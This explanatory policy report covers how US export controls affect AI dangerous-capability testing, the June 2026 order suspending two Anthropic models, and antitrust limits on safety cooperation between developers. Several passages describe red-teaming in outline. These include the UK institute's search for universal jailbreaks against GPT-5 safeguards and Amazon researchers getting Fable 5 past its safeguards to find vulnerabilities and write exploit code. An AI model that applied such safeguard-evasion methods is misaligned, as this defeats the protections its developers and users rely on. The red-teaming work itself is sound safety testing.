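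Some developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. This takes many answers, often collected through many accounts, and a large evaluation can look similar. A researcher who sends 2,000 questions in ten different wordings, and repeats each five times, makes 100,000 requests. Legislators have begun to define unauthorised access with distillation in mind, including in the Collaboration Act, a US bill of July 2026 on AI security cooperation. A definition based on the number of requests or a breach of the terms of service could cover a large evaluation too. A definition limited to people who use the answers to train a competing model would exclude most evaluators, though a researcher who published all 100,000 answers might still have to explain what others did with them.

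## How do export controls affect dangerous-capability tests?

Frontier developers test whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Export controls restrict some of the information these tests produce, so even an expert hired by the developer may need permission from the US government. The restrictions can apply when a tester shows the information to a foreign colleague in the same office. An American developer can usually share sensitive biological information with experts from allied countries, but needs government authorisation if the information concerns agents designed or modified for military use. Getting that authorisation can take longer than the test itself.

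### What a test produces

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how developers test such models. Evaluators ask the model short factual questions, hold long conversations with it and give it tasks with many steps. They also record how easily they got past its safeguards.

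Dangerous-capability tests produce prompts, answers and experts' notes on which answers were right. An overall score, such as 41 correct answers out of 60, reveals no technique, so a developer can usually share it freely. The answers are more sensitive, and an expert's correction of a wrong answer may be the most sensitive material.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that export controls cover information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, where two of the article's co-authors work, asked plain questions of public models from four American developers. Working with an expert on the military export rules, it judged that every model had produced information those rules probably control, in at least one category of military item. The institute did not build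 anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

A test held entirely in the United States can still involve exports because of the deemed-export rule. If an American tester in Washington emails controlled results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the email counts as an export to the United Kingdom. U.S. permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose, so the rule mostly affects visitors and staff on temporary visas. It also applies after the test, when engineers need to see the dangerous answers to repair the safeguards.

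British and EU export law mostly controls information that leaves the territory, and has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. A developer in London could usually show its own results to a Canadian in the same office without a licence. But American rules still apply to information from the United States after it goes abroad. If a British institute shows such information to a Brazilian employee in London, that may count as a re-export to Brazil.

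### The Commerce Department's rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. The EAR's control list includes certain pathogens, their genetic material and the technology for producing them, according to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*.

For much of this biological technology, BIS requires no licence if the recipient is from a country in the Australia Group. The group's 43 members, which include most Western allies, coordinate their export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. A British or Canadian biologist can therefore see most EAR-controlled test results without waiting for a licence.

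An expert from another country usually needs a licence. One exception, GOV, covers exports to a foreign government agency or an international organisation that is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. The recipient must use the information for official purposes. The exception could help a government scientist, but not a consultant hired to test a developer's commercial product.

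The EAR also bar Americans, anywhere in the world, from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. An American who persuades a model to describe part of that process might worry that this counts as assisting weapons design. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the rule should not cover such tests, since testing a model is very different from developing a weapon. That seems right, because in an honest test there is no weapons programme to assist. But they wanted BIS to confirm it, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Excluding foreigners from the team would not remove this worry, since the rule applies to Americans.

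Broader "catch-all" controls can apply even to items that are on no list. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that for more than 30 years the EAR have prohibited exporting any American product, software or technology when the exporter knows it is for certain dangerous uses. These controls matter less to honest evaluators because they depend on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans.

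### The State Department's rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the "technical data" needed to make them. Virtually every release of technical data to a foreign person, including in an informal conversation, needs authorisation from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), which administers ITAR.

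Some ITAR exemptions cover trade with Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but they exclude controlled information about biological agents. A British expert who can read an EAR-controlled answer without a licence may therefore need State Department authorisation to read an ITAR-controlled answer in the same file.

Deciding whether the ITAR or the EAR covers a piece of information can take a specialist hours, and a single test can produce thousands of answers to sort. The team also can't know beforehand what the model will say. A cautious lawyer may therefore plan for the ITAR even if most of the results turn out to fall under the EAR, or under neither.

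### Why secrecy removes an exclusion

Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude much public knowledge. The EAR exclude "published" information and "fundamental research" (research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret). The ITAR exclude general scientific principles and information in the "public domain", but information can qualify as public in fewer ways than under the EAR.

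These exclusions should normally apply if a model only repeats a journal article. They are much less useful when the model combines scattered facts into instructions that no single source contains, and evaluators most need to know about those cases. Making the model public doesn't solve this, because an answer to one user is not a publication available to everyone.

Developers have good reason to keep such answers confidential, but confidential results generally don't qualify as published information or fundamental research. A developer could remove much of its EAR problem by publishing the full transcript on its website, but that would also make the transcript available to anyone seeking a weapon. Publishing only a summary is safer, although a foreign expert couldn't use it to check the model's reasoning.

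### A team of four

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has three weeks to test a new model before release. It hires an American, a Briton, a Canadian and a Brazilian, whose country is outside the Australia Group. The three foreigners are on temporary visas, and each has only ever held one nationality. Some test results contain unpublished biological information that the EAR control, and a few answers fall under the ITAR.

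| Team member | EAR-controlled results | ITAR-controlled results |
|---|---|---|
| American | No licence needed, though the limits on assisting weapons programmes apply | No authorisation needed |
| Briton | Usually no licence needed | Authorisation needed |
| Canadian | Usually no licence needed | Authorisation needed |
| Brazilian | Licence needed, unless an exception applies | Authorisation needed |

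The developer applies to both agencies on the first day. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, approval can take a month or more. If it takes 35 days, it arrives two weeks after the test ends. During the test, the Brazilian can see neither kind of controlled result, while the Briton and the Canadian can see only the EAR-controlled ones. The developer can delay the release or leave the most sensitive answers to the American. A month may be an underestimate, since Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS processed licence applications more slowly on average during the period it covers.

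BIS, which administers the EAR, considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department, which administers the ITAR, considers every citizenship the person has held. If the Canadian had been born an Iranian citizen, BIS would treat a release to her as an export to Canada, but the State Department would treat it as an export to Iran as well and would very probably refuse to license it.

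A month's wait is less of a problem for a large developer with a regular team, even if each test takes only three weeks, because both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A developer that tests models every few months could apply once, well before the next test. The delay is harder to avoid when an unexpected result requires a specialist not named in the authorisation, or when a small evaluation firm wins its first contract a month before the work begins.

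Developers can also divide the work so that foreign experts write questions from published sources and Americans read the controlled answers. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defence contractors and universities already use to manage such arrangements. These plans combine access restrictions with staff screening, logs, training and audits. They reduce the risk of accidental access, but they don't replace the licence a foreign expert may need to see a file.

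Researchers can also test by proxy, with the same uncertainty as in proxy tests of image models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development risk inadvertently breaking national security laws or treaties, especially in uplift studies, which compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. Researchers therefore often measure how much a model helps with safe laboratory procedures instead. Export law is only part of the reason. Weapons treaties matter too, and the real procedures would be dangerous to teach even if they were legal.

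### OpenAI's complaint to the White House

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), replied to the White House's request to identify rules that hinder AI. Most of his 11-page letter was about electricity, manufacturing and jobs, but it also called for removing "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He asked BIS and DDTC either to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive" safety work, or to confirm that companies did not need them.

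The letter also listed criminal liability for child-safety red-teaming, differing state laws, public-records requests for technical data that companies share with the government, and rules on where federal data may be stored.

Lehane complained of a "lengthy license approval process", but did not describe a test that OpenAI had cancelled or a licence that had arrived too late. The letter shows that a major developer considered export law a problem, but does not show that the law changed what OpenAI tested. OpenAI also stood to gain from many of the other changes it requested, including relief from state laws for companies that work with federal testers.

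### Joint testing with the UK institute

Export controls can affect the kind of testing that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did with OpenAI over several months. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week.

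OpenAI gave AISI's testers unusually deep access, including versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. It also switched off its account-banning system during the tests. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation, and retrained some of its classifiers. By the end, AISI found that universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while testers were developing them.

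Much of this material, such as an internal policy or a description of a safeguard, probably isn't a controlled biological technology. The risk comes mainly from the answers testers get from a model with fewer guardrails. Because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, AISI's staff should be able to see many EAR-controlled answers without a licence. They would need State Department authorisation for any answers covered by the ITAR, even though they work for an allied government.

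OpenAI's account does not mention export licences. Perhaps the testers produced nothing that required one, or OpenAI already had authorisation. Either way, export law did not prevent this collaboration, which led to repairs, but it could still have limited the questions testers asked.

Joint work also continued after the June 2026 export order against Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July. But the assessment covered hacking ability, and the model's developer was about to release it for download. The assessment is therefore little evidence of whether an American company can easily share biological test results from an unreleased model.

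In September the institute lost some of its access to American models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although it gave similar US organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither report shows that export licensing was the reason. A company might withhold a model for commercial or political reasons, and an exception for evaluations would not oblige it to share the model.

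### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy rules under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" to include information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists. Americans also need authorisation to see it.

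The US government has claimed that nuclear secrecy law covers even information that private citizens put together from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban. A model that combined public facts into a weapons design would raise the same question, and its developer might have no employee with the security clearance to check the design lawfully.

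*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made room for a civilian nuclear industry, which required the government to share some Restricted Data with private firms. Separate Energy Department rules control assistance to foreign nuclear energy programmes and can also cover conversations with foreign nationals inside the United States.

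Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the government do the most sensitive testing. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. Its specialists could ask questions and judge answers that Anthropic's staff were not cleared to see. The agency then wrote a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier distinguished worrying from harmless nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

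This arrangement lets a developer improve its safeguards without learning the secrets those safeguards protect. However, the developer has to wait for available government specialists and may not learn exactly what its model got right. Private contractors can still test less sensitive subjects. Amazon used Nemesys Insights to test its Nova models for radiological and nuclear risks, through red-teaming exercises followed by structured questions and uplift studies, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

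### The proposed exception

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to start by issuing guidance. The guidance would explain which licences suit an evaluation, set a deadline for decisions on urgent applications, and confirm that good-faith biosecurity testing does not break the EAR's limits on assisting weapons programmes. That confirmation would need only a few lines and would also help teams with only American members.

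Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a new EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption, which would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists without applying for each person. The agencies could limit eligibility to specialists from low-risk countries, require staff screening, security measures and record-keeping, and audit the organisations from time to time. Bloomfield and colleagues would like the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests too, since developers usually run these alongside biological ones.

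For the team in San Francisco, the ITAR exemption would make the most difference. The Briton and the Canadian could see all the controlled results from the first day, instead of only those under the EAR. The Brazilian might gain nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, named Brazil among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Pathogen expertise is different from chips, but an agency looking for low-risk countries would probably not start with Brazil.

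By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either agency had issued the guidance or the exceptions. The November rule covers chips and access to data centres, and formally rescinds an older rule on AI exports that the department never enforced. The State Department can write narrow ITAR exemptions without new legislation, as it did in August 2025 for certain activities involving unmanned underwater vehicles (State Department, 2025).

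Security is the main objection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that partners in evaluations of weapons-related abilities could gain access to sensitive national-security information. Anyone who stole a file of a model's most dangerous answers, with expert corrections, could skip much of the work of finding them. This is a good reason to prefer an exception with screening and audits to the general authorisation that Lehane requested. He mentioned "vetted personnel" in his letter but did not say who would vet them. Nationality alone is a poor test, since American employees can leak files too.

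A different objection is that export controls give developers a reason to test. Just Security argues that if a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer is probably the exporter because it decides who can use the model. Civil liability does not require intent, so the developer could be liable even if the user jailbroke the model. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it an "unsettled question" whether a provider exports anything when its model answers a foreign user.

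If the developer is liable, it has good reason to find such answers before release. But, as with tests for child abuse images, prosecutors could use the results against a developer that released the model unchanged. Under export controls, they could cite the results to argue that a violation was wilful. An exception for sharing results during evaluations would preserve the developer's reason to test, because it would still be responsible for what the released model told the public. A general exemption for model answers would remove that reason.

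No AI evaluation is known to have led to a penalty under either set of rules. The main recent BIS cases that Miller & Chevalier describe involve ordinary commerce. Cadence Design Systems faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip-design exports linked to a Chinese military university, and Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chip-making equipment. An evaluator who shows a transcript to a British colleague is an unlikely target by comparison. But BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in the 2026 fiscal year, and has requested a further increase to more than double its enforcement team.

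## What happened when a model itself was export-controlled?

Export controls on AI had mostly concerned chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The public regained access to Fable 5 almost three weeks later. The order cut off security teams that were using the models to find and fix flaws, and it interrupted European officials' plans for access. There is no public record of the order cancelling a specific safety evaluation.

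### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

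At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

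On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under the EAR, BIS can send such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has regularly sent these letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about specific customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

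The Anthropic letter was much wider, requiring a licence for every foreign person, whether a hospital's security team in Canada or a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and an EAR provision on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but considers it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds.

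Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications. Consulting them would have taken longer, but they might have asked what would happen to allied governments' testers.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

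When someone in London sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, the answer crosses the border but the model does not. Whether the developer has exported anything depends on what the law treats as the controlled item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model as possible controlled items.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The part of the order covering weights had the firmest basis in export law, but customers never receive weights. The control would instead affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, which made it a direct threat to safety work.

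A model's answers can contain controlled information, such as instructions for making a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without specifying which answers worried him or which controlled items those answers could help someone make.

The claim that access counts as an export is the hardest to defend. BIS took the view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. The deemed-export rule likewise requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS does not count potential access alone as a release.

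The essay expects the government to argue that access to a model resembles a transfer of technology if a rival can copy the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

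In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked this authority. The critics have the better argument on remote access alone, though there is much less pressure for a court to decide now that the order has been withdrawn.

### Effects on safety work

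The best-documented harm was to cyber defenders. A former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to reverse the order, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the shutdown.

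The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. No public account describes the order stopping a researcher's work or delaying a project. Anthropic built a new safeguard during this period, so safety work continued, but perhaps with fewer people.

The evidence on overseas government testers is mixed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute helped test the model's safeguards before its release. Under the order, the institute would have needed a licence to use the model again. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and heard there was "zero chance". But there is no record that a British test was under way when the order arrived.

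Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the export-control order took that access away days later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency did not start testing Mythos 5 until September. The order was in force for only 18 days, so it cannot by itself explain most of that delay, and it cannot have prevented the British institute from testing Mythos 5.1 in September.

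Independent researchers overseas lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, but no named study is known to have ended as a result. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If that lets Anthropic sort users by nationality, a similar order could cut off only foreigners. American defenders would benefit, but foreign researchers would be worse off than last time because American customers would no longer share their interest in getting access restored.

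### Could the order discourage people from reporting flaws?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

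The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was, since the company named models that could do the same thing. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that CAISI does this kind of work for the department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

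Anyone who finds a flaw now knows that reporting it could take a product away from millions of people. This won't always deter them, since Amazon reported a flaw even though it is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose. But a security researcher who relies on the model might keep quiet, or tell only the developer. Developers might also share less with officials. An unnamed lawyer told Bloomberg Government that a company has little reason to work with the government if it thinks inaccurate government tests could lead to such drastic action.

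These are predictions, and no one has documented anyone withholding a report because of the order. Anthropic made reporting easier afterward by opening a programme for outsiders to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to notify the government of significant ones.

The government has a reasonable reply. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns. On that account, developers have less to fear if they fix reported flaws quickly, which is a useful incentive. The talks that followed also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them, though some of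 this continued earlier cooperation.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which makes defenders' work harder. Weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had shown, so blocking it in Fable 5 probably took little away from attackers.

A shared standard for how serious a jailbreak is would make the consequences of reporting one easier to predict. Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The standard would reassure people who report flaws only if the government said what score justifies a restriction. The government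 should also have some say in the scoring, because developers benefit from low scores.

### The approved list

In his 26 June letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the group as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and Semafor reported that it included government agencies. There are no published criteria for joining the group.

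| User | Mythos 5 from 12 June | Mythos 5 from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign consultant to a listed organisation | Licence needed | Licence apparently still needed |
| British government tester | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| American at an unlisted organisation | No licence needed, but Anthropic had cut off access | No licence needed, but still no access |

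The list took two weeks, while an ordinary export licence can take a month or more. Approval also applied to organisations instead of individuals, much as in the exception that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for biosecurity testing. An American evaluation company on such a list could have its British and Brazilian employees start work on the same day.

The list has serious gaps as a template for evaluators. Its wording covered employees, but developers often hire outside experts for a single test. It left out allied governments. It also did not cover Fable 5, the public model, so a listed organisation could use the model with fewer safeguards but could not test the safeguards on Fable 5. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", which would make it risky to plan a long evaluation around it.

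### The lawsuit and later rules

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes. It also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency-powers statute bars the government from restricting.

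No ruling had become public by early December. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that BIS could send another letter at any time. Kessler gave that reply some support in July, when he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the White House's voluntary process. Under that process, set up by an executive order on 2 June, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

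BIS has not publicly settled when using a model counts as an export. Its November rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The licence requirement applies to the chips, so BIS could restrict remote computing without deciding whether a prompt and its answer are an export.

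Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a control based on the technical features that make a model worrying. All developers would then know the threshold before releasing a model, and BIS could exempt their foreign safety staff and allied government testers from the start. Congress could write the same exemption into the Remote Access Security Act.

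## When does safety cooperation between rivals break antitrust law?

Rival AI developers can usually warn each other about a dangerous flaw without breaking US antitrust law. The legal risk is much greater if they agree to hold back their models until they have fixed it. Testing each other's models, writing common standards and acting together against companies that copy their models carry a risk between these two. No American court is known to have ruled on any of these activities among AI developers, but a class action about slowing down is now before one. It was filed within a week after the heads of several leading companies publicly discussed the idea in September 2026.

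### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Each of these takes at least two parties, so a developer that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate section 1. Two executives can make an agreement over lunch without writing anything down, and a court can infer one from how their companies behave. But companies that merely do the same thing, like neighbouring petrol stations that match each other's prices, have not made an agreement, even if each expects the other to follow.

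Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court usually judges it under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefits with fewer restrictions. Plaintiffs rarely get past the first step. The law professor Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had dismissed 97% of the previous decade's rule-of-reason cases at that step.

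A few kinds of agreement between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts do not consider the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could count as limiting output, because rivals would be promising each other to hold back new models. If a court agreed, the developers would lose without being able to argue that the danger justified the pause.

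Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to agreements that would normally be automatically illegal. In 1984 the Supreme Court did so for a limit on how many college football games could appear on television. The limit plainly restricted output, but the court applied the rule of reason because sports teams need some common rules to have a product at all. It still struck the limit down. AI developers would struggle to use the same argument, since each of them can make a model without the others.

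A stronger argument is that a restriction is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Suppose two developers test each other's models and agree not to publish any flaw for three weeks, so that engineers can repair it. Because this delay helps the tests work, a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. If the developers also agreed not to release a new model for a year, they would struggle to justify that as part of the testing.

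Losing an antitrust case is expensive because successful private plaintiffs collect three times their loss, plus legal fees. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $2 each a month for six months, their loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Any one defendant could have to pay the full award, and federal law gives it no right to make the others contribute. The Justice Department can also prosecute individuals, who face up to ten years in prison, though it generally reserves prosecution for secret cartels. Even if federal officials approve of a safety project, state attorneys general and consumers can sue over it.

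### Why safety is a weak justification

In the 1970s an American engineering society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so companies could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful in their industry.

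In 1986 the court applied the same reasoning to dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The court replied that insurers and patients were entitled to make that choice for themselves.

These cases leave room for some safety arguments. Developers can argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, which is an ordinary benefit of cooperation. They would struggle to use the usual argument for a coordinated pause, that they agreed to compete less because competition makes AI dangerous.

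Felstead suggests that a court might see frontier AI differently because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. That distinction seems weak, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court knew this when it ruled. He also suggests that courts might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by an evaluation. This is more persuasive, because such a pause restricts much less than a general ban on price competition.

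Courts and officials also have reason to distrust industries that cooperate for the public good. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme that was supposed to speed up pollution-control technology. The department alleged that the companies had used the programme to delay installing the equipment. The defendants settled without admitting this.

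### Five forms of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaw reports | Low | Adding prices, launch dates or plans for new products |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models | Access to unreleased models, or a right to block a rival's launch |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | Requirements that shut out small developers, or a promise not to exceed the standard |
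| Joint action against model copying | Moderate for sharing warnings, high for joint refusals to serve | A shared blacklist, or an agreement on who may use new models |
| Agreed delays | High | Fixed dates, penalties and checks on compliance |

A flaw report, such as a description of a jailbreak, helps a rival repair its model, which benefits customers, and reveals little about how to compete. The antitrust risk begins when technical staff who are already talking also discuss what they plan to release and when. ProMarket warned that an alliance of large companies formed to protect the internet's most important systems from AI risked violating section 1 because its members would share sensitive information and best practices. The warning makes sense for sensitive information but seems too pessimistic about best practices.

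The same problem is more serious in cross-testing. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns roughly how good it is and can guess when it will be released. The companies could reduce this risk by giving access only to a separate testing team and reporting the results through an outsider.

Common standards are normally legal, and many industries could not function without them. But they can break antitrust law when companies use them to exclude competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with more than 200 recruits, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1988. AI developers could similarly exclude competitors by setting a safety standard that requires an evaluation only the richest companies can afford.

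Developers that act together to stop copying risk breaking antitrust law. American developers accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation. The American developers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, within the limits of privacy law, and each could decide for itself whom to ban. If they agreed to ban the same accounts, a court might see a group boycott. The nearest precedent is a 1941 Supreme Court ruling against American fashion houses, which in the 1930s had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court ruled that this was illegal even if the copying itself was unlawful, because companies may not set up a private system to punish it. Modern courts are more tolerant of some joint refusals, but they still worry about the kind of market power that a group of most leading developers would have.

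Developers could also make copying harder by limiting new models to trusted customers for the first few months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that this works only if every company with a comparable model does it, since a copier needs access to just one, but an agreement to do so would look like a limit on output. In the article's second example, several companies might be willing to give the government 90 days with a model before release, instead of the 30 in the White House's voluntary process, if their competitors did too. But if they agreed on 90 days, they would be agreeing to keep products off the market for two extra months.

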